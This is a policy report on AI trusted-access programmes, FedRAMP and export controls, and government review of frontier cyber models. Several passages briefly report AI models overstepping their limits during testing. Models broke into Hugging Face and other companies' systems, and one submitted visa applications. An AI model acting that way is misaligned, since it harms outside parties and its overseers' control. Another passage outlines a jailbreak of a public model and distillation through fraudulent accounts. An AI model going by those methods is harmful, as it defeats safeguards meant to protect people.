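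### Why the same defect can justify refusal but not revocation

FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High partly because agencies already used it, which looked like giving in. A simple calculation shows why a reasonable official might do the same, and why that is a bad position to be in.

Suppose a cloud product has a defect that will cause each customer $1 million of expected harm. Choosing a different product at the start would cost the customer an extra $0.5 million, but replacing this one after the customer has moved its data and trained its staff would cost $3 million.

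Before anyone adopts the product, officials should refuse it, because avoiding $1 million of harm would cost each customer $0.5 million. Once customers have adopted it, revocation based on the same defect and the same evidence would make each of them spend $3 million to avoid that $1 million of harm, a net loss of $2 million. With 50 customers, revocation would cost $150 million and prevent $50 million of harm.

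More generally, officials should refuse a product when its expected harm exceeds the cost of choosing another, and revoke its approval when the expected harm exceeds the cost of replacing it. Here, a defect that would cause between $0.5 million and $3 million of harm per customer justifies refusing a product but not revoking its approval. If a company can get customers to adopt its product before officials finish their review, a defect in that range is no longer enough to keep the product out.

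Officials can still close the product to new customers, who have not yet paid to move in and can avoid the harm for $0.5 million each, while letting existing customers stay. BIS is doing something similar by licensing the Korean plants to operate but not to expand, and FedRAMP will do so with Rev5 certificates between June 2027 and the end of 2028. Such a freeze may also get the defect fixed. Suppose the repair would cost the company $20 million, and the company expects $30 million of profit from new customers. It would then pay for the repair to lift the freeze, although it could safely ignore a threat of revocation that officials would not carry out.

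#### What makes revocation affordable

Three arrangements can lower the cost of leaving. The figures are again invented.

| Situation | Harm from staying | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tied to the product | $1 million | $3 million | Stay |
| Certificate about to expire, customer prepared for it | $1 million | $0.8 million | Leave |
| A third of the work on the product, the rest with a second supplier | $0.33 million | $0.25 million | Leave |
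| Compatible substitute available | $1 million | $0.7 million | Leave |

An expiry date helps if customers believe officials will enforce it. A customer that knows its product must qualify again in three years can set its contract to end on that date and keep its data in a form that other products can read. If officials always extend the date, customers will not prepare, and the cost of leaving stays at $3 million. Expiry also helps a chip plant less, because the plant cannot replace its American machines within a year, however much warning it has. The annual licences give Washington a regular chance to refuse, but they do not greatly reduce the harm a refusal would cause.

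A cap on reliance keeps a second supplier in use. If the first loses its trusted status, the customer has already trained its staff on the second supplier's product and only has to move the remaining third of its work.

Officials, like customers, can withdraw trusted status more easily when they have a ready substitute. The FAA could take back Boeing's power to certify its 737 MAX aircraft because the agency's own inspectors could do the work. BIS could end the plants' validated status because the licensing system was still in place. An agency that dismisses its inspectors after delegating their work makes every later revocation harder.

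Customers will not always pay for these precautions themselves. In the first example, a customer tied to the product stays and suffers $1 million of harm, while a prepared customer leaves at a cost of $0.8 million. Preparing saves only $0.2 million, and only if the defect turns up. The larger benefit is that a company whose customers can leave has a reason to prevent defects, which helps every customer, including unprepared ones. Officials therefore have good reason to require portable data or a second supplier when they certify a product, before anyone depends on it.

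The calculation assumes that officials know the expected harm. They did not know it for GCC High, because the reviewers could not assess most of the product. The calculation also counts only costs to customers, but a breach of a government system can hurt the people whose records it holds. Both problems make the case for staying look stronger than it is.

### Exclusion over terms of use

A government can also exclude a company that has not broken any certification conditions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a supply-chain risk after they disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

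Two courts reached different results in 2026. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws, so the company remains excluded under one of them despite its win in California.

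The government's argument has some force. A military that builds a model into its operations depends on a company that can change the model, and a company that objects to certain uses might change it to prevent them. But any developer that updates its own models could do the same, whether or not it has asked for restrictions. If that ability is the risk, the Pentagon should want the same technical safeguards from every supplier, such as a fixed copy of the model that the developer cannot alter. The department could have declined to sign the contract if it objected to the requested restrictions.

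A company that loses trusted status normally returns to the ordinary rules, as Samsung did when it lost its validated status but could still apply for licences. Anthropic's designation as a danger to the supply chain leaves it worse off than a supplier that has never sought any status. The grounds also differ, because FedRAMP revokes a certificate when a provider breaks a published rule, and the provider can return it to good standing by complying. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the dispute by dropping its terms, but that would have changed what the military could do with Claude without changing the company's technical control over the model.

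The 2025 VEU removals are closer to the Anthropic case, since BIS alleged no violation there either. But BIS applied its new policy to the foreign-owned plants as a group, so none of them had to wonder whether it was removed for something it had said. If a company can be excluded for objecting to a contract term, other companies have a reason to be less frank with officials, and both FedRAMP and the VEU programme rely on companies to report their own problems.

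## How AI companies verify the users of restricted models

In a trusted access programme, an AI company verifies its users and gives those who pass more capable or less restricted models than the public gets. Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded as a supplier, and its rival OpenAI each choose which outside organisations and people may use their models with fewer restrictions on computer security work.

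No law requires these programmes, so they are closer to self-regulation than to the validated end-user scheme for chip plants. The companies write the conditions, choose the members and can remove them. The US government takes part mainly by helping Anthropic review applicants for the least restricted access.

### Why developers hold capabilities back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported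 the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it.

A model that finds such a flaw can help either the people who repair it or the people who want to exploit it, and the developer often can't tell from the request alone which group is asking. A server's owner and a thief might both ask for proof that an attacker could break into it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, which also blocks many honest defenders. A trusted access programme lets the company judge the user as well as the request.

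According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. When Anthropic released the first Fable model in June, it sent some high-risk questions to a less capable model instead. Approved users mostly get the same model without such blocks.

One test suggests that a person who cheats their way into the lowest tier of approved users gets only a small part of what Claude Opus 5.5 can do, though Anthropic ran the test on its own model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that the model attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With the public safeguards, all 50 attempts stopped at the first prompt. With the safeguards for the lowest tier, 46 attempts were blocked at some point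 and four succeeded. Anthropic puts the model's score on this benchmark at 67.6 percent without safeguards.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". It named 17 participating organisations, eight of them banks or other financial firms. OpenAI also gave government testers in the United States and Britain a specialised cyber model to evaluate.

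The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red covers research into new flaws and simulated attacks that the system's owner has authorised, and only organisations can apply. Blue loosens the restrictions on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. Red also loosens them on Astra, but its members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work.

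OpenAI says it weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but it does not explain how much each factor counts. Individuals have to pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in.

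The key makes it much harder to steal an account remotely, but it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the account or lending it out. Biometric Update reported that existing members had to have one by 1 September, but OpenAI's help page now says 1 October, so the company may have extended the deadline.

OpenAI is quicker to withdraw individual access than FedRAMP, which usually accepts a corrective action plan first. Individuals can lose approval if they turn off the required security settings or no longer have a qualifying key. They then have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI can be strict because the person keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account and nobody else depends on the approval.

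The checks are mostly secret. Support staff cannot tell rejected applicants what the checks found or override the decision. Secrecy is reasonable because a fraudster could use a published list of checks to prepare. But it also means honest applicants can't find and correct mistakes, and OpenAI's system has made mistakes. OpenAI says it corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the error had let in people who should have failed.

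### Project Glasswing and the programme that absorbed it

Anthropic began with a short list of large organisations when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The 11 named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

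In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic says it chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the announcement did not list the requirements or name the new members.

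Meanwhile a separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security professionals do more with Anthropic's other models. In October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
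| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual proves their identity with a physical photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It also needs evidence of competence for Red Team Access. A company's own team might show a recognised security certificate, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and name the team's leader. A testing firm can offer just one piece of evidence, such as recent credit for finding a published flaw or accreditation as a FedRAMP assessor.

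When Anthropic accepts FedRAMP accreditation, it relies partly on a judgment that the US government made for another purpose. If FedRAMP puts an assessor on a corrective action plan, as it did with Kratos, the firm keeps its accreditation while it carries out the plan and could still present it to Anthropic. Anthropic does not guarantee approval to firms that meet its listed requirements, but a weakness in one certification scheme can spread to others that rely on its results.

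Anthropic also asks applicants to attest to their own security measures, which for the upper tiers include using devices that the organisation controls and running background checks on staff. Software enforces some of the conditions. For example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in either upper tier loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. But software cannot confirm that an employer carried out its background checks, and Anthropic does not say whether it audits them.

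The October merger also set easier requirements for existing members than for new ones. According to Pogorelec, Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without reapproval for the models they already use. Under Anthropic's current rules, running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for that tier. A new applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic chose many Glasswing members because an attack on them would do great harm. That is a good reason to help them defend themselves, but it does not show that they need the fewest restrictions. The exemption covers only older models, so it should matter less as members switch to newer ones.

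#### What the companies check afterwards

Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and staff can review the flags. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have an agreement that it will store none of their data. These may include the customers with the most sensitive work, and Anthropic has less to examine if one of their accounts is misused. It plans to offer a system that runs the automated checks on data in the customer's own storage. OpenAI requires something similar for GPT-6 Cyber when a project's data is not stored.

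Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Neither company appears to set a date for members to requalify, so a member that was bought or dismissed its security team might keep its access until someone noticed. New security rules do force some checks. From 15 December 2026, for instance, Anthropic will stop letting Defense Access members use long-lived keys, the codes that connect their software to its models.

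Neither company appears to disclose how many applicants it rejects, how many people use its programme, or how many approved users it has suspended. BIS publishes the name, address and permitted goods of every validated chip plant, so anyone can look up who owns a plant, as the Wisconsin Project did. Nobody outside Anthropic can look up who owns most members of Glasswing.

### Approving an organisation and approving its users

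When an AI company approves an organisation, the organisation usually chooses who can use the model. An administrator at an approved bank can add people without a new application, but in Anthropic's upper tiers those people must belong to the team the bank named and meet the security requirements. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users, and if the organisation has a Team plan, which Anthropic sells to smaller groups, the approval covers every user on it, whatever their job. OpenAI may likewise check a business as a whole instead of asking each employee for identification.

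So an independent researcher may face a closer identity check than a bank employee with the same access. The bank knows where the employee lives and can dismiss them, which may be a better safeguard than a passport photo. But the AI company relies on the bank to know and supervise its employees, much as the American cloud provider in the earlier example relied on its reseller.

The more users a restricted model has, the more likely it is that at least one account will be stolen or misused, even if almost all users are careful and honest. Suppose that each account independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of theft or misuse. The chance that 50 accounts all get through the year safely is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of at least one case. For *n* accounts with a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

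| Accounts | Chance of at least one case in a year | Expected cases in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 700 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 200,000 | Almost certain | 200 |

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but the numbers of accounts are realistic. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations fills the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people will have Anthropic's least restricted access. The 200,000 in the last row is also plausible, because Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

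To bring the risk for 5,000 accounts down to 5 percent, the companies would have to cut the yearly risk per account a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent. Security keys may achieve much of this reduction for theft, but they do little about dishonest employees.

Account thefts within one organisation are not independent, because an intruder who takes over a company's network might get all 25 accounts. In the extreme case, where an organisation's accounts are always stolen together, there are only 200 separate chances of a theft, and the probability of at least one falls to 18 percent. Each theft would involve 25 accounts, so the expected number of stolen accounts would still be five.

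With this many users, the companies should expect some misuse and plan to find it quickly. If criminals misuse five accounts in a year and each stays open for 30 days, they get 150 days of use in total. If monitoring catches each account within three days, they get at most 15. OpenAI appears to accept that some misuse will occur. Its *Request Daybreak Access* states that identity checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse," and the company relies on other safeguards as well.

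### Who obtained access without permission

There is good evidence that unauthorised people use American AI models, but most of it concerns models that anyone can sign up for. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's models without its permission. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the hacking tools, Artex. The NCSC's report doesn't show that resellers had obtained the restricted models.

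In February 2026 Anthropic also accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). It said they used the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and Chinese labs got around this through services that resell access to American models.

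In September 2026 the US government issued an advisory about large-scale copying of American models. AI companies routinely distil their own models, so the complaint is more about false accounts and broken terms of service than about distillation itself. The copying matters for trusted access programmes because a model trained on a restricted model's answers may acquire some of its abilities, and the new model's developer could then offer them to anyone.

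The most direct evidence on restricted models comes from Anthropic itself. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. This is mildly encouraging, but those models had been available for only a few months, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had noticed.

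Published counts of suspended accounts are rough. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. It banned more accounts in total, and the period ended before Glasswing began. Outsiders could judge much better whether the vetting works if they knew how many members had been suspended and how many users had been approved.

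### Whether the delay gives defenders enough time

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos was that defenders needed a head start. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. By that forecast, the head start will end between December 2026 and June 2027.

Defenders have used some of that time. The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months, and by October Glasswing had helped find more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates over the summer, while attacks had not risen comparably. This would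 be expected if the delay was working, but other AI tools probably contributed to the fixes, and the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported came soon afterwards.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 6,000. After six months, 24,000 known flaws would remain unrepaired. Another month of restricted access would allow 6,000 more repairs, whereas finding flaws faster would only add to the backlog. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws would also be useful to attackers. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company launched a free service that scans open-source projects and proposes repairs, and a programme that sends engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport.

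#### Favouritism

AI companies choose who gets early access to their restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It argued that restricted access gave the AI companies "the best of both worlds", since they could sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks appeared on both Anthropic's April list of partners and OpenAI's. Three of the five sell security products and compete with smaller firms that did not have the same access.

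The overlap could arise without favouritism, because large security companies protect many customers and anyone choosing critical defenders would probably pick several of the same companies. OpenAI says that a purchase alone cannot guarantee approval. Both companies have also widened access, and Anthropic now aims to approve individual researchers and small firms for Defense Access within two days. The criticism still applies to the upper tiers, where individuals cannot apply and outsiders cannot compare successful applicants with rejected ones. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects.

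Google has adopted the same approach. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. With more programmes, a rejected defender has more places to apply, but a dishonest applicant can also try each company in turn unless the companies share what they learn about applicants.

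#### Open models

Identity checks cannot control who uses a model that anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so users can run it on their own computers, where no company can watch their requests or close their accounts. If such a model can do what Mythos does, checking who uses Mythos no longer keeps that ability from criminals.

The attacks the NCSC described suggest that many criminals don't need the restricted models. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Better vetting of Mythos users would not have stopped an attacker who used an open model to find an exposed password.

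That objection is much weaker for attacks that depend on finding unknown flaws, as long as restricted models are better than open ones at finding them. The checks then keep the best tools from most criminals while maintainers fix the flaws. Once open models catch up with a developer's older models, the developer could relax the checks on those with little loss and concentrate on verifying the users of its newest ones.

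## Government selection of trusted partners for frontier models

Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the developer of a powerful new AI model can let federal officials examine it before release, then work with them to choose the first outside users, called "trusted partners" in the order. Until then, AI companies had chosen the members of their trusted access programmes largely by themselves.

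### The order of 2 June

Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test measures a model's cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

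Under the framework, a developer would take a model through four steps:

1. It asks the government whether the model is covered.
2. If so, it gives officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its secrets.
3. It releases the model to other trusted partners, which it has selected in collaboration with the government.
4. It releases the model to everyone else.

The order has no rule for the fourth step. The 30 days end when partners get the model, although many news reports describe the period as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

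The stated purpose of early access is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Trump also told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partner". The order also does not name an official to choose the partners, although it gives the NSA's director the decision about models.

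Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause reflects the limits of his power as well as his policy. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a compulsory permit system would soon fail in court without an existing law behind it or a new one from Congress. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who did not take part might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves.

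### The directive against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with the restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It shut the models off for all customers that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying. A company that had already checked its users' nationality, as the proposed cloud rule would require, might have been able to keep serving Americans.

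The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It said the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no company could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

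Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive. As a result, only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute is on record. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same, the recall kept very little from attackers. But officials may have known of something worse that they did not put in the letter.

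The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the action the first known use of export controls of this kind. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog said the law was a strained fit for this case. It pointed out that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The control-list entry that would have covered the model itself belonged to the AI diffusion framework, which the same administration had abandoned.

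The government relaxed the directive in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that exporting them no longer required a licence (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a phrase broad enough to cover much more than computer security.

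The chip plants that lost validated status had months to prepare, but Fable's users had no warning. Acting without warning is reasonable when people are using a model to attack computers, because the attacks would continue during any notice period. It is harder to defend for a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, officials had described to the company only verbally.

### OpenAI's limited preview

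Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release, according to The Information. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisation they were.

Accounts differ on who chose the trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. Altman wrote in a staff memo, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is the best evidence of the three because Altman was explaining the arrangement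 to his own employees and had no obvious reason to overstate the government's role.

Who chose a partner matters if that partner misuses the model. OpenAI is responsible for the choice if it picked the partner and only passed the name to officials, but if officials approved the partner, OpenAI can point to their approval. The word "collaborate" in the executive order doesn't specify who chooses, so each side could blame the other.

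OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune (2026)), but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a broad release, while officials worked out a process they could repeat for later models. The administration gave the go-ahead on 8 July, and the company released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

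### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department work with companies that volunteer. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to the June order, in which Trump asked for a body to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the fixes. Anthropic says this work is the bottleneck for defenders. The clearinghouse could also make partner selection more useful by giving each partner a different program to scan and sending the maintainers one list. Without that coordination, 20 partners scanning the same popular program would find many of the same flaws.

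Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Semafor noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to opt in without a briefing.

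People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, fewer employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Several officials would take part, rather than a single office. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft and persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a model during development.

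Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the results more accurate, because officials test nearly the same model that customers will use. But a review just before launch comes too late to prevent harm that a model does earlier. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. In August, Meta became the third large developer to report that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

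The framework does not cover open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours when officials worried about it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. A better defence of the exclusion is that a review would mostly burden American competitors of the Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models and over whom the American government has no say.

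By September, companies were competing to become trusted partners without knowing how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand how the programme worked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear who had access to it.

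### The autumn accord

The White House then turned to how developers run their own safety work. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

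The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These reports cover the period before release, which the framework largely misses, but they depend on companies noticing what their models do and admitting it.

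On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines for their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines of 31 December for an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the January deadline to review compliance. None of these commitments concerns the choice of trusted partners, and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

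### The scheme stage by stage

In practice, a developer's model and a trusted partner both need government approval, so the table covers them separately. "Absent" means the executive order does not address the point. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps.

| Stage | Review of a model | Choice of a trusted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Cyber capability is the public criterion; the threshold is secret | Secret, if officials have written any; only the purpose is public |
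| Conditions | Secret, apart from the leaked rules on storage and staff access | Absent; the developer's own terms apply |
| Monitoring | Access logs during the review, according to leaks; nothing public about later checks | Absent; the developer watches its customers |
| Removal | Absent; Commerce used export controls on Fable 5 | Absent |
| Appeal | Absent | Absent |

A hospital that wants early access to a new model does not know which office to contact, whereas an applicant for validated status can at least read the factors officials consider and knows who votes and when to expect a decision.

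There is no public information on how the government would monitor its partners, so it is probably relying on developers to do so. Developers already monitor approved users of restricted models, but they may be reluctant to cut off a partner that officials favoured, and the order gives them no way to report a partner.

In its statement on the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration who would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. The order includes the usual clause denying anyone a right they can enforce in court, so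 a rejected company would have to find another law to sue under.

Drift, the main weakness of the validated end-user programme, should be a smaller problem here because a trusted partner's privilege ends when developers release the model to the public. That took 13 days for GPT-5.6, and few companies change owners or dismiss their security staff in that time. The risk returns if officials use the same list for every new model, which would be the easiest way to run a repeatable process. A partner approved in 2026 could then still be receiving models in 2030 without another review. The risk also returns for models like Mythos that developers never release to the public, because early access to them has no natural end.

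### Whether a voluntary review amounts to licensing

The clause in the order states the official position, and the White House has kept calling the framework voluntary. Critics on the left and right dispute this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had made a similar argument on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited release.

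A developer's choice can be put as a simple calculation. Let *D* be the cost of waiting for a review and *R* the cost of a recall like Fable 5's. Let *p* be the chance of a recall if the developer releases without a review, and *q* the chance if it releases after one. Waiting pays when

*D* < (*p* − *q*) × *R*

Suppose waiting for a review costs a developer $100 million in lost sales and a recall costs $1 billion. If the review cuts the chance of a recall from 20 percent to 5 percent, it saves an expected $150 million, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the developer waits even though no law requires it. Before 12 June, most developers would have put the chance of a recall close to zero, since the government had never recalled a model. One use of export controls may therefore have changed the behaviour of every leading company, and officials need not repeat it often to keep the effect.

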